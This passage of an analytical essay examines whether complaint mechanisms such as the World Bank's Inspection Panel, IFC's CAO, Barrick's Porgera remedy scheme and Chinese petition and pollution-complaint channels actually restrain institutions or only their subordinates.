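An office can also start investigations itself, which helps where people are too frightened to complain or have never heard of the lender. In September 2008 CAO decided that IFC's earlier investments in Wilmar merited an audit. IFC's board approved a fourth investment the following month anyway. CAO's head then opened an inquiry into that investment without waiting for a new complaint, and the audit found that IFC had repeated the same kind of mistake. However, CAO's rules confined the inquiry to issues arising from the complaint of July 2007. An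 office needs the power to choose the issues it investigates as well as the projects.

Systemic reviews are probably the best of these remedies for harm that follows from an institution's rules. A reviewer can compare many cases and look for what they have in common, much as CAO did when it looked for the underlying causes of IFC's failures. But a systemic review doesn't return land to anyone who lost it, so an institution should not offer it as a substitute for hearing individual cases. *A tragedy of juridification in international development finance* (2021) also raises the worry that more rules and complaint offices make it easier to blame failures of strategy on staff who broke a policy.

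None of these remedies would let an office decide a contestational complaint, and there are good reasons not to give unelected officials that power. The office could at least publish the objections it can't rule on and send them to the bank's directors. In the invented land deal, the directors would then know that sixty families had objected to the lease, not just that twelve had asked for more money for their trees.

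### The waivers at Porgera

A company that runs its own scheme can narrow complaints further, because it decides which harms count and what people must give up to receive a remedy. *Failures of redress* notes that the United Nations expects companies to set up grievance mechanisms for people harmed by their operations. Barrick Gold, a Canadian mining company, created a special one for women whom security guards had raped at its Porgera mine in Papua New Guinea. It called the scheme Olgeta Meri Igat Raits, or "All Women Have Rights".

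The scheme had advantages over a court. According to a statement by Barrick Gold, women could make a claim in confidence and without providing proof, and the legal strength of the claim did not matter. Another company account, *The Porgera Joint Venture*, describes eighteen months of consultation with experts and local people.

Human rights investigators at two American law schools studied the scheme for three years and concluded that the effort to provide packages to 120 rape survivors fell far short of international standards, according to Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Company's Remedies for Rape in Papua New Guinea Deeply Flawed* (2015). Their main criticisms, as summarised in EnviroSociety's *Olgeta Meri Igat Raits?* (2016), were that the scheme covered only sexual assault, although people had long accused mine staff of other violence; that claimants and their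 communities had too little say in the design; and that a woman had to promise not to take legal action against the company to receive a package.

A waiver like this rules out a lawsuit, so a scheme that uses one can leave the company less restrained than it would be with no scheme at all. Suppose a woman has a one-in-five chance of winning $200,000 in court, which is worth $40,000 on average, and the company offers her $10,000 to give up the claim. She may be right to accept if she needs money for an operation now, but the company still pays $10,000 instead of the $40,000 it could expect to pay in court.

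Something like this happened at Porgera. EarthRights, a legal group that represented some of the women, described a client who was angry about the offer but felt unable to refuse it because she needed medical treatment. As far as the group knew, the only women who refused to sign were its own clients, who thought they might have other options. This suggests that many of the others signed because they had no lawyer, not because they thought the package was fair.

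Waivers can be fair. Lawyers routinely negotiate them, and a company has little reason to settle a claim if the claimant can take the money and then sue for the same injury. But claimants need to understand what they are giving up. EarthRights objected that most women in the scheme lacked the resources to understand this, and it considered a waiver improper for such serious abuses.

In 2015 Barrick reached an out-of-court settlement with EarthRights' clients, so no court ruled on the abuses or the waivers. The mine closed in 2020, when the government of Papua New Guinea refused to renew its lease. It reopened at the end of 2023 under a new company, in which Papua New Guinean shareholders, including the state and local landowners, hold 51 per cent. Under the scheme, no woman could have raised the question of who should own the mine and profit from it.

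## Whether decisions change: the record of the development banks

Barrick's scheme could pay the women it accepted, but it had no authority over how the company ran the mine. The critics' third premise is that complaint channels generally have this limit, so people may get some redress while the institution's decisions stay the same. The development banks provide the best evidence. Many of them have independent accountability mechanisms, which are complaint offices separate from the management they investigate, and most of these offices publish an account of each case.

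The fullest count of results is Accountability Counsel's *Accountability in action or inaction*, published in November 2025. The researchers read the public records of 2,270 complaints filed with 16 mechanisms by the end of 2022 and noted every commitment by a bank or its client that they could find. They also conducted 45 interviews about 25 of the complaints, mainly with complainants and the groups that had supported them. Accountability Counsel is not neutral, since it represents complainants and campaigns for stronger mechanisms, but its data is online, so anyone can check the coding.

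### From complaint to completed promise

The study's summary covers all 2,270 complaints, its main text covers 1,796 closed ones, and its appendix covers 2,147 closed ones. The table uses the 1,796, which exclude complaints to the European Investment Bank because that bank published too little about their outcomes.

| Stage reached | Complaints | Per 100 closed complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1,796 | 100 |
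| Accepted as eligible | 448 | 25 |
| Ended in an investigation report or a mediated agreement | about 330 | 18 |
| Led to at least one commitment | 255 | 14 |
| Had at least one commitment completed | 174 | 10 |

The figure of 330 is an estimate, based on Accountability Counsel's finding that 73 per cent of eligible complaints reached a report or an agreement. The study gives no separate total for investigations that found a breach of the rules. The share of closed complaints that led to a commitment is between 13 and 15 per cent on all three bases. The choice of base matters more for eligible complaints, where the share with a completed commitment is 31 per cent in the summary and 43 per cent in the main text, partly because the main text separately counts some complaints that the mechanisms had merged.

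Three-quarters of complaints fail at the eligibility stage. Of the cases in which a mechanism finishes an investigation or mediation, roughly four in five produce a commitment. So most complainants who get nothing never get a hearing. Critics usually describe a different failing, in which an institution hears the complaint and then does as it likes.

Some of these refusals are reasonable. A mechanism can do little about a project its bank did not finance, and the World Bank's Inspection Panel is not allowed to hear complaints about procurement. But Accountability Counsel doubts that the mechanisms apply their criteria consistently. The 10 per cent figure is also a poor measure of restraint because it leaves out whatever complainants achieved informally. The Panel is as likely to close a complaint outside its formal process as within it.

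### Which complaints succeed

In *The World Bank as an enforcer of human rights*, Zvobgo and Graham (2020) examined complaints to the Inspection Panel and the CAO from 1993 to 2017. They expected complaints to do better if they concerned indigenous communities, forced resettlement or severe environmental damage, because the Bank had adopted new policies on all three. They found strong support for this expectation on indigenous communities, weak support on resettlement and none on environmental damage. A rule that complainants can cite therefore seems to help in some cases but is not enough by itself.

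They also found that complaints supported by a non-governmental organisation (NGO) succeeded much more often. Accountability Counsel's figures show the same pattern. NGOs supported only 13.5 per cent of closed complaints, but 42 per cent of those that led to commitments. The mechanisms accepted 26 per cent of unsupported complaints as eligible, and 65 to 79 per cent of supported ones, depending on whether the supporters were local, international or both.

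Zvobgo and Graham suggest that the link between NGO support and a complaint's success may be mainly due to screening, because NGOs choose which complaints to support. Suppose an NGO supports the 20 strongest of 100 complaints, and its support has no effect on the outcome. If 15 of those 20 succeed and 20 of the other 80 do, supported complaints still succeed three times as often, at 75 per cent against 25 per cent.

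NGOs clearly help, since many communities had never heard of the mechanisms until an NGO told them. But their help complicates the case for the mechanisms, because an NGO with lawyers and press contacts might have won some of the same concessions without a complaint channel. In the formula for restraint, that raises q, the probability that the institution would have changed its decision anyway.

### Who reports that a promise has been kept

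The appendix to Accountability Counsel's study counts 1,758 separate commitments, of which 900, or 51 per cent, were complete. Banks or their clients cancelled 6 per cent and had not finished another 12 per cent when monitoring ended. The rest were still under way or had no known result.

Even the figure of 900 depends largely on reports from bank management, most of which nobody has independently verified. At the Inspection Panel, where management usually monitors its own action plans, 284 of 412 commitments count as complete, or 69 per cent. At the CAO, which monitors commitments itself, the figure is 277 of 553, or 50 per cent. The gap is what one would expect if managers exaggerated, but it does not prove that they do, because the two offices deal with different kinds of projects and promises.

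The Olkaria geothermal project in Kenya shows that a completed plan can leave problems unresolved. The Panel confirmed that the Bank had mishandled the resettlement of Maasai and other families. Management later reported that it had completed every action in its plan, including five extra houses for families that the original resettlement had missed. Community members told Accountability Counsel that 14 families had needed houses and that the five were inadequate. They also alleged that the company had bribed people with 40,000 shillings each to say that the plan was complete. In Nepal, an interviewee described a villager who received 20,000 rupees although the paperwork recorded 2 million.

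Most interviewees nevertheless said they would complain again. This is weaker evidence for the mechanisms than it seems, because few interviewees had an alternative, and people without one could keep complaining even if the mechanism hardly restrained anybody. If a complaint costs a family $50 in travel and lost work and has a one-in-ten chance of bringing $1,000, it is worth $100 on average. A family with no other option should therefore make it, although nine in ten such families would lose their $50.

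However, the interviewees had often faced much worse than the expense of a bus fare. They described retaliation, violence or threats in 84 per cent of the complaints, and their willingness to go through the process again suggests that they thought they had gained something. Several communities aimed to "ensure that this type of harm does not happen to others", which they could pursue even if they expected no remedy for themselves. But the sample probably makes the mechanisms look better than they are, because Accountability Counsel reached most communities through NGOs and left out people whom an interview might have retraumatised.

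### Repair without restraint, and restraint without repair

The most useful distinction in the data is between commitments that repair harm and those that change what a bank does. In Haiti, more than 400 families lost their land to an industrial park that the Inter-American Development Bank had funded. Through mediation, more than 50 of them won replacement land by 2025, and hundreds more won training or equipment, but the park stayed. In Liberia, workers and farmers complained about a biomass company that an American government lender had backed, and won changes to the lender's policies. The company failed and sold its assets, and the people it had harmed are still asking for a remedy.

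A critic can acknowledge any number of such remedies and still argue that the bank treats them as a routine business expense. The strongest evidence against the third premise would show that complaints change projects and rules.

| Subject of the commitment | Made | Completed | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's own rules, procedures and training | 331 | 203 | 61% |
| Changes to a project | 123 | 64 | 52% |
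| Compensation | 115 | 53 | 46% |
| Livelihoods | 86 | 34 | 40% |
| Environment | 136 | 55 | 40% |

Banks are therefore more likely to fulfil promises about their own written procedures than promises about other people's incomes, partly because writing a manual is easier than restoring a livelihood. Still, this pattern fits poorly with the critics' expectation that an institution will pay off individuals to avoid changing its procedures.

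Far fewer commitments involved the kinds of change that matter most. These made up about 15 per cent of the 900 completed commitments: 109 process changes, 17 policy changes, 3 project cancellations and 3 project suspensions. Accountability Counsel defines a process change as one that helps staff comply with existing policy, so most of the 109 probably made the banks follow their rules more closely without changing what the rules allowed. The 17 policy changes include any to the complaint offices' own policies. Even if all 17 concerned lending, they would average about one every twenty months across all the institutions in the study.

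Nearly all of these rule changes came from investigations. Of the 22 policy changes that banks promised, 21 followed an investigation, as did 169 of the 176 process changes. Mediation, by contrast, produced 50 of the 69 promises of cash. If complainants increasingly choose mediation, they may get more money while the banks change less.

These counts can't establish how much the mechanisms restrained the banks. A policy change that protects every family in the path of future dams counts as one commitment, and so does a staff training day. Managers may also have planned some of the 109 process changes before anyone complained. The counts also leave out deterrence.

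The figure of three cancellations covers only cases in which a bank or its client promised to cancel and then did so. It leaves out lenders that withdraw without making such a commitment. The Asian Development Bank, for example, cancelled its loan for a sewage plant in Rawalpindi, Pakistan, after people complained about the seizure of land. It then had no leverage to get them compensation. *Beyond Remedies* (Gutiérrez and Berry, 2026) argues that mechanisms have helped delay, suspend or end several projects despite their limited formal powers, through political pressure, publicity and the lenders' control of the money. Its cases were selected, so they can show that this happens but not how often.

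Negotiation can also change a project before the worst harm occurs. In Phnom Penh, families facing displacement by an airport expansion used the CAO to negotiate a change of plan that let them stay. One of them said they would have lost their homes without the complaint. But the families also reported that the CAO's conditions for the talks restricted their protests, much as the local authorities had done. Any pressure they gave up by accepting those conditions has to be weighed against what they won.

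### Four decisions and their rival explanations

People often credit complaints with four decisions in particular. In each, the lender did something it had not planned to do, but something other than the complaint could plausibly explain the change.

The first complaint to the Inspection Panel, in October 1994, concerned Arun III, a dam in eastern Nepal that would have cost about $1 billion. Bank staff defended the dam, the Panel recommended an investigation, and in August 1995 the Bank withdrew. However, a new president, James Wolfensohn, had taken over in June and had no personal stake in his predecessor's plans. The Bank mainly cited the financial and administrative risks to Nepal, and Nepali critics had long argued that the country could not afford the dam. The Panel may have helped Wolfensohn do what he was already inclined to do. An Indian state company began building a larger version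 of the dam in 2018.

The link is closer in the China Western Poverty project, which included the resettlement plan in Qinghai that Tibet campaigners opposed. The Bank's Board approved the loan but held back the money for Qinghai until the Panel had reported. After the Panel found violations, the Bank proposed ambitious and very expensive remedial steps. China dropped the Qinghai component so that work in two other regions could go ahead, according to an official account that Accountability Counsel quotes.

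The complaint therefore made the Bank's money harder to get, until China no longer wanted it. But the United States, the Bank's largest shareholder, had opposed the loan, and without that opposition the Board might never have made the money depend on the Panel. Suppose that protests and American pressure alone had a 0.4 chance of stopping the Bank's part in the resettlement, and that the Panel raised that chance to 0.8. Half of the credit for the result would then belong to the Panel, and the other half to the protests and American pressure.

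In Uganda, villagers complained to the Panel about a road project whose workers had sexually abused local girls. The Bank cancelled $265 million of funding for the project in December 2015, before the Panel had investigated, so the Panel's findings cannot have caused the cancellation. The complaint may have done so by bringing the abuse to senior managers' attention. But NGOs were also publicising the abuse, and the Bank had other complaints about the contractor's work.

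The later effects of the Uganda case are probably better evidence of restraint than the cancellation. The Bank set up a task force on sexual violence in its projects, and from 2021 the Bank could bar contractors who failed to meet their obligations to prevent such abuse. These rules apply worldwide. A newspaper report alone might have led to the cancellation, but the Panel's investigation gave the Bank a detailed account of how its supervision had failed.

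The fourth case concerns Bridge International Academies, a chain of low-cost private schools in Africa. IFC owned a stake in Bridge until 2022. In September 2020 the CAO, on its own initiative, began investigating child sexual abuse at Bridge's schools in Kenya. A press report in 2023 alleged that IFC's managers had interfered with the CAO's work. A law firm later found no intent to obstruct but concluded that IFC could have cooperated more promptly and rigorously, according to *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026), an article by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.

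In March 2024 IFC agreed to pay for counselling and other support for survivors, although it had sold its stake two years earlier. In Jambi, by contrast, it had reported no action once its link with the company ended. IFC also adopted an approach to "responsible exit" in 2024 and an interim framework for remedial action in 2025. The World Bank Group task force expects these changes, together with the Bridge decision, to reduce disputes over what IFC owes people after it leaves a project.

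Publicity may instead explain the payments, since it made it very hard for IFC to do nothing for abused children. The new rules on remedy also began earlier. An outside review commissioned by the Bank's boards had already recommended such a framework, and IFC published a draft in 2023, a year before it agreed to the Bridge plan. The case may have sped up rules that were already in preparation. Earlier complaints still contributed to those rules, since the review examined IFC's accountability and the work of the CAO.

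All four complaints had powerful allies, caused a scandal, or both, so it is hard to tell how much the complaint channel contributed. A village with a less shocking grievance should not expect the same response. But the channel can deserve some credit even when campaigners were also involved. In the China case, campaigners could quote the Panel's findings, and in the Bridge case, the CAO investigated when no complainant had asked it to.

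### Officials who expect an appeal

The best statistical evidence that outsiders can change officials' behaviour in advance comes from a related procedure, requests for information. *When Does Transparency Improve Institutional Performance* (Honig, Lall and Parks, 2022) examined about 20,000 projects that 12 aid agencies had financed in 183 countries since 1956. Staff and independent evaluators had rated each project's success from 1 to 6. All 12 agencies eventually adopted policies that let people request information about projects, and nine also let people appeal to an independent body if the agency refused.

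The researchers compared agencies with and without each kind of policy, before and after adoption. Information policies in general raised ratings by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Policies with independent appeals raised them by 0.29 points, enough to move a project from the middle of the ranking to almost the 60th percentile.

Honig and colleagues found no sign that ratings had been rising before the appeals began, which counts against the possibility that agencies adopted appeals just when they were becoming better run. They also found that another mark of a strong information policy, a rule that agencies must disclose documents unless they have a compelling reason not to, had no detectable effect on ratings. The benefit therefore seems to come from the appeals and not from a general commitment to openness.

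The World Bank decided only 71 appeals between 2010 and mid-2019, all but ten of them after the project had ended, too late to improve it. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from officials who expected future appeals. In countries where someone had already appealed, Bank staff tended to spend a larger share of later project budgets on preparation and supervision, and the projects did better. The effects were larger where an appeal had succeeded.

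Even an appeal that failed completely by the usual measures of a complaint channel could make officials more careful. In 2011 an activist in the Turkish city of Bartın asked the World Bank for information about a disaster recovery project. The Bank refused, and she lost two appeals because the information did not exist. A staff member who handled the case recalled that "[we] were all frightened", and the office began to pay closer attention to the rules.

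Complaint mechanisms could deter officials in the same way, because they also let outsiders demand an independent judgement of what staff have done. But the study concerns refused requests for documents, and its measure of success is whether a project met its objectives efficiently. A dam can produce all the electricity its planners promised and still flood a village whose residents are not fairly compensated. Fear of exposure may do more to prevent mistakes than to prevent harms the agency considers acceptable.

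The benefit was also about twice as large in countries with the most active civic groups and the freest press as in countries with the least active groups and the least free press. Villagers under a repressive government can therefore expect less from an outside complaints body, even though they may need one most.

### The institution's own assessment

The nearest thing to an official view of the World Bank's mechanisms is the March 2026 draft by the task force on their merger. The task force concluded that the Panel, the CAO and the Dispute Resolution Service were "operating effectively" overall. It credited several Panel and CAO investigations with improving how the Bank and IFC manage social and environmental risks, and many more with leading to remedial action. It was less positive about the Panel's limited mandate and about cases in which IFC had already left the project.

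The task force reviewed nine cases, interviewed people on all sides and drew on its members' own experience, but it did not conduct a formal evaluation. One complainant told it that the plan that followed an investigation had not dealt with what mattered most to the community. In CAO surveys, however, companies and local complainants were about equally satisfied with mediation, rating it seven or eight out of ten. This is a good sign that mediation treats both sides fairly, though not that it restrains power.

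The task force judged the three offices mainly by how well they fulfil their current mandates. An office that is not allowed to make recommendations can fulfil its mandate without changing any decisions. The offices also work on a modest scale, with 60 open cases and a combined budget of about $25 million. According to the Bretton Woods Project, the Bank released the task force's final report only after its Boards had approved the merger, so campaigners could not check beforehand what had changed since the draft.

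The task force also wrote that none of the three offices was in crisis, but three months later the CAO was. In early 2022 it had begun looking into complaints from people in Cambodia who said that IFC-backed lenders had trapped them in predatory loans. According to ICIJ, the CAO's report found that IFC had broken its own policies when it vetted and supervised six lenders, and that borrowers had suffered as a result. Bank Information Center's *Statement on the World Bank Group Board’s Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026) lists loss of land, hunger and increased risk of suicide among the harms. IFC's managers replied that the policies did not apply to microfinance, so the CAO had no grounds to investigate.

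The directors sided with management. In a statement that IFC (2026) published on 24 June, they said there had been "no policy noncompliance". They also approved a special plan to help the 18 complainants, for example by restructuring their loans or deferring repayments. Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia* (2026) contrasted the statement with the CAO's specific finding that IFC had not met its obligations. The head of the CAO, Janine Ferretti, resigned the next day "in the wake of the Board's decision", as she wrote in *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti* (2026).

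The directors have a reasonable argument about authority. They approve IFC's policies, and a complaint office that could extend those policies to new subjects would be making rules of its own. They have promised that when they next update the policies, they will consider whether to cover borrower protection. But management had raised the same objection in 2023, withdrawn it and let the investigation continue, then raised it again after the CAO had found against IFC.

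There is a plan, and the CAO will monitor it, so Bank Information Center overstated the case when it argued that the decision freed management from any duty to write an action plan. IFC also promised to support a financial ombudsman in Cambodia and to improve the certification of about 65,000 credit officers, so the complaint may yet change how Cambodian lenders behave. However, the Board approved the special plan only "on an exceptional basis", which makes it a poor precedent for later borrowers with the same grievance.

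On 6 July CAO (2026) announced that the Board had ordered it to suspend its other cases about the protection of microfinance borrowers and to accept no new ones until the directors discussed the policy. CAO must also ask 11 more complainants in Cambodia whether they would like the same help as the first 18, without an investigation. They may do well to accept, since the help would come sooner and an investigation might end as the last one did. But if they all accept, IFC will have repaired some of the harm without anyone examining how it made those loans possible.

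## Whether complaints restrain the top or only its subordinates

What a complaint achieves depends a great deal on what the people at the top want. The CAO's report on the Cambodian loans, for example, might have ended some careers if the Board had already been unhappy with IFC's managers.

Political scientists call the two levels principal and agent. A principal delegates a task to an agent, as IFC's Board does to its managers. Agents usually know more about their own actions than their principals do, and they may use that advantage to avoid work, please a client or meet a lending target. A complaint can restrain an agent by giving the principal information that it lacked and is willing to act on. In that case the principal only does what it would have wanted to do anyway.

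### Fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, used this idea to defend the United States Congress against critics who accused it of neglecting its duty to supervise federal agencies. They replied that the critics were looking for the wrong kind of supervision, "police patrols", in which legislators examine a sample of an agency's work for violations. Congress relied more on "fire alarms", procedures that let citizens and interest groups check an agency's decisions, accuse it of breaking the rules and seek a remedy.

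Legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions a year and 20 of them break Congress's rules. A committee that examines 100 decisions at random will find about 2 of the 20. If people complain about half of the 20, the committee will learn of 10, and the complainants will do most of the searching. Legislators can also take credit for helping the complainants.

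Scholars disagree about how much control this gives Congress. According to Lupia and McCubbins's *Learning from Oversight* (1994), some think officials mislead legislators so systematically that delegating power amounts to abdicating it, while others think oversight largely prevents this. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* finds that congressional oversight significantly affects what agencies do. But Hall and Miler (2008) point out that such procedures sometimes work only if individual legislators intervene, and when several could, each may leave the job to the others.

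An alarm also helps only against an agency that has departed from what Congress wants. If a town complains about a highway that Congress ordered, the agency can show that it followed instructions, and Congress learns nothing that would change its mind.

The theory explains why a powerful body might willingly set up a complaint channel, since it is an easy way to supervise staff. Lall's data on international institutions fit this explanation fairly well. About half of the link he found between campaign groups and accountability mechanisms comes from groups based in an institution's five most powerful member states. Those states have the most influence over the staff, and they stand to gain a good deal from other people's complaints when the work is hard to monitor.

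### Powerful members of the World Bank

The political scientist Mark Buntaine tested the theory on the World Bank. In his doctoral dissertation, *Caught in the Middle* (Buntaine 2011), he describes the Inspection Panel as a fire alarm for the Bank's member governments. He and his assistants coded 74 complaints and 960 project evaluations from four development banks, and he interviewed 54 staff members.

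Buntaine also asked whether a Panel investigation changed what the Bank later lent to the same country. Some people at the Bank had feared that the Panel would make staff afraid to take on dams and roads. Buntaine followed more than 120 borrowing countries year by year, controlling for factors such as the number of projects each received and the effectiveness of its government. Countries with a past investigation were slightly more likely to get another environmentally risky project, and the amount they borrowed for such projects did not detectably change.

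Buntaine concluded that staff had responded by following the environmental rules more carefully. His evidence was that countries with one investigation were less likely to face another complaint, but this result appeared only when he left out India, which had four complaints, and even then it was only marginally significant.

His interviews are more persuasive. Staff told him that involvement in a Panel case could badly damage a career, and after a case in Albania the Bank dismissed an employee, which he says is almost unheard of there. The African Development Bank, which received its first such complaint only in 2007, was more relaxed. One of its employees said the World Bank was always afraid of civil society groups, while staff at the African bank were "not afraid". When campaigners demanded more environmental studies of the Gibe III dam in Ethiopia, the World Bank insisted on them, while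 the African bank was ready to go ahead without them. But the African bank also enforced its environmental rules much less strictly, so the Panel cannot be the only reason for the difference.

In a later article, *Accountability in Global Governance* (2015), Buntaine again used the Panel as his test case and concluded, more specifically, that complaints alter the Bank's lending when they strengthen oversight by powerful states. Campaigners need powerful governments to punish the Bank, and those governments need campaigners because they cannot watch every project themselves. As examples of government oversight, the dissertation notes that the United States and some European countries had consistently voted for inspections that borrowers opposed, and that a complaint about the Yacyretá dam in South America figured prominently in a 1997 American congressional hearing on funding for the development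 banks.

The dissertation's finding of no fall in risky lending is compatible with this conclusion. Suppose ten countries each face a complaint, and powerful governments take an interest in two of them. If the chance of another risky project falls from 50 to 20 per cent in those two and stays the same in the other eight, the average fall is 6 percentage points, which a study could easily miss.

If Buntaine is right, villagers who complain to the Panel depend on the interest of a few rich governments. Their complaint may restrain the Bank's staff when those governments dislike what the staff have done, but his article gives no reason to think it would stop a dam that those governments wanted.

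The villagers also have to be free to complain. According to the dissertation, the Bank was more likely to approve risky projects in countries with fewer civil liberties. Buntaine suspects that the Bank and its borrowers prefer places where they expect less opposition, although repressive governments may simply ask for more dams. If he is right, some of the harm that complaints prevent in one country may happen in another where people are afraid to complain.

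### An experiment with Chinese polluters

The best experimental evidence comes from *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024), which studied 24,620 large industrial plants in China. Automatic monitors measure the plants' emissions every hour and publish the results, so regulators and the public can see which plants exceed the limits. More than a third still exceeded them in 2019. Almost all the large polluters the researchers visited had the equipment to comply but sometimes switched it off to save energy.

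The researchers randomly assigned the plants to three groups. For eight months in 2020, volunteers did nothing when a plant in the first group broke its limits. When a plant in the second group did so, volunteers complained privately by messaging the regulator, using its website or hotline, or telephoning the company. For the third group, they posted the complaint on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and tagged the local regulator. The public and private complaints had essentially the same content.

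| Group | Share of plants | Violations | Sulphur dioxide in air emissions | Organic pollution in waste water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 1/7 | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Private complaint | 5/7 | 24% lower | No significant change | No significant change |
| Public complaint | 1/7 | 62% lower | 12.2% lower | 3.7% lower |

Complaints could have reduced pollution at some plants but increased it at others, if regulators had moved inspectors from one group to the other. To check, the researchers had volunteers cover 95 per cent of the plants in some cities and 70 per cent in others. In the cities with more complaints, plants that received none did not pollute detectably more, and the air contained about 3.5 per cent less sulphur dioxide, though that estimate is imprecise.

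The regulators already knew about the violation from the emissions data, but a complaint showed them that somebody minded. They said in interviews that local politicians expected them not to hurt production or jobs, but that unrest over pollution could end their careers. They therefore had reason to be lenient when nobody was upset. A public complaint weakened that reason because other angry people might see it and act together.

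To test this explanation, Buntaine and colleagues paid a company to add about ten "likes" and "shares" to half of the Weibo posts, which otherwise received fewer than one on average. Regulators replied to the promoted posts about 40 per cent more often and were over 60 per cent more likely to document an inspection. Ten likes is very few for a Weibo post, so the regulators must have been watching closely. But plants that received several private complaints did not improve more than plants that received one.

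A complaint channel can make complaints much less effective by keeping them secret. The World Bank's Panel publishes its findings, but it is supposed to avoid the press while an investigation is open, when publicity might do the most good. Secrecy protects people from reprisals and can help mediators reach a settlement, but a channel can publish a complaint without naming the complainant. The Chinese volunteers' public posts worked even though the volunteers revealed nothing about their backgrounds.

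The experiment's large effects are evidence that complaints restrained companies and local regulators, not the central government. The volunteers asked regulators, through state-approved channels, to enforce limits that the state had set. Nobody posted that the limits were too lax or called for the government to close the steel industry. The complaints helped the central government get its own rules obeyed.

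### Petitions over the heads of local officials

China's central government has long invited people to report its subordinates. The petition system, *xinfang* ("letters and visits"), lets people take grievances to offices at every level of government, including the national one in Beijing. A farmer cheated by county officials can therefore appeal to their superiors. Local governments have sometimes intercepted petitioners on their way to the capital, presumably because they worry about what central officials will learn.

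In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Chen, Pan and Xu tested whether local officials respond to that threat. They posted requests for help on the websites of 2,103 county governments rather than going through the petition offices. In each request, a man explained that he and his wife had lost their jobs, that they supported a sick mother and a son at school, and that a local committee had refused them a welfare payment called *dibao*. The researchers chose at random whether he added anything else.

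| What the man added | Share of counties that replied |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% |
| He and others in the same position would see what they could do together | About 42% |
| He would have to report the problem to higher officials | About 40% |
| He was a loyal, long-standing member of the Communist Party | About 36%, not a significant difference |

Counties replied more often when the man threatened joint action or threatened to tell their superiors. Loyalty to the party did not reliably help him. The threat of joint action also made officials about 10 percentage points more likely to reply publicly, while the threat to tell their superiors had no clear effect on public replies. Officials who fear joint action apparently want the people who might take part to see that they are listening.

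However, a county could reply without providing a remedy, and might have answered the threatening messages with more polite explanations of why it could do nothing. The family did not exist, so the experiment could not show whether a real family would have received any money.

The two Chinese experiments differ on whether threatening to tell superiors works. In some of their private messages about pollution, Buntaine and colleagues threatened to tell higher levels of government, and the regulators did not respond any more than usual. A likely reason is that higher officials could already see pollution complaints made through the national hotline and website, so the threat added little. They had no similar way to see a neighbourhood committee's decision about one family's welfare payment. If this is right, the threat works best when superiors do not already know about the problem, as the theory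 of fire alarms would predict.

A petition system can restrain local officials and help the central government at the same time. Suppose a county leader keeps half of the money Beijing provided for farmers who lost their land. The farmers petition the province, which makes the leader repay them and then dismisses him. Other county leaders now have a reason to be honest. Beijing has learned which of its officials steal, which is hard to find out in a country with few independent newspapers and no competitive elections. The farmers may also conclude that the central government is on their side and that one corrupt man caused their troubles.

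Chen and colleagues cite research finding that helpful replies make rural people more supportive of the regime. Some of that support is deserved, because the government did help. But the farmers could never challenge Beijing's decision to take their land. The petition system may even make that decision easier to carry out by removing the corruption that had made people angry about it.

Officials can also control who else hears about a grievance. Fewer than 5 per cent of the county forums published messages immediately. The rest reviewed them first, so officials could learn that a hundred families had the same complaint before the families learned it from each other.

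### From a restrained agent to a restrained principal

Complaints restrain agents when someone who can punish them or hurt their careers is likely to notice. The evidence for this is strong, especially from the pollution experiment. Showing that complaints also restrain the principal would require evidence that it gave up something it had decided on and still wanted. Neither Chinese experiment tested for this, and Buntaine's work on the World Bank does not show it.

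A complaint channel can greatly reduce harm by restraining subordinates without restraining the leaders above them. Suppose a government makes 100 harmful decisions a year. In 70 of them, local officials disobey the national leaders, and in the other 30 they carry out the leaders' policy. A new complaint channel prevents 42 of the 70 and none of the 30. Harmful decisions fall by 42 per cent, but the channel has not restrained the leaders. They may be more powerful than before, because their subordinates now obey them more often.

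Kramarz and Park (2016) make a related criticism of environmental institutions in *Accountability in Global Environmental Governance*. They ask why accountability mechanisms have multiplied while the environment has deteriorated. One of their answers is that the people who set up environmental programmes don't have to answer for their design. For example, nobody is held to account for writing a weak logging rule, even though an official may have to answer for breaking it.

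Restraining agents still matters. A family whose house floods because an engineer skipped a survey has little reason to care whether the minister approved. Agents may well cause most of the harm that people complain about, and no principal can do much without them. But nobody can use these studies to predict how a channel would treat a complaint against the policy of whoever controls it.

### Principals that tie their own hands

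Defenders of grievance mechanisms can reply that principals sometimes restrain themselves. Zvobgo and Graham write that the World Bank was the first international organisation to "effectively tie its hands" by submitting to the judgement of independent experts. Once a principal has published its rules and promised to let an independent office check whether it follows them, the office's findings are harder to ignore, because the principal has to explain why it disagrees with an office it created and praised.

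The reputation a board would lose by ignoring a published finding may be enough to decide close cases. Suppose that loss is 3 units. The board will give up a project worth 2 units to it and keep one worth 5. Published findings can therefore restrain a principal on matters it cares about a little, but will tend to fail on those it cares about most.

The Cambodian case shows how a board can avoid having to say that it would tolerate a breach. The directors denied that there had been one, and they could do so because they had the final say on what the policy meant. Rules would bind a principal much more tightly if somebody else had the authority to interpret them, as a court does with a statute.

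### Rivals at the top

The most promising reply is that "the principal" is often several people who disagree. The World Bank's Board represents both the rich countries that supply much of the Bank's money and the countries that borrow it. A complaint may give one side evidence to use against the other, which may change the Board's decision. A World Bank (2020) resolution on the Panel allowed a single director to request an investigation in special cases of serious alleged violations, so a director who had lost a vote on a loan could still ask the Panel to examine it.

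In the Qinghai dispute, the American and German directors had voted against the loan, and the Panel's findings strengthened their position. China was a member of the Bank with a voice on the Board, as well as a borrower, but it did not get the Bank's money for the resettlement. So the complaint helped to restrain one of the Bank's principals, though China could carry on at its own expense.

The complaint from a few villages about sexual abuse by road workers also had serious consequences for the national government of Uganda, another member state. The government compensated survivors and prosecuted those responsible, and the Bank withheld new lending from 2016, according to Zvobgo and Graham.

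In both cases, however, the government that had to give way needed something from stronger members. It is much harder to find a case where a complaint made the United States give up a project it wanted the Bank to finance. Rivalry restrains a principal only if its rivals are strong enough to damage its interests, so this reply gives little reason for hope where one power controls the channel alone.

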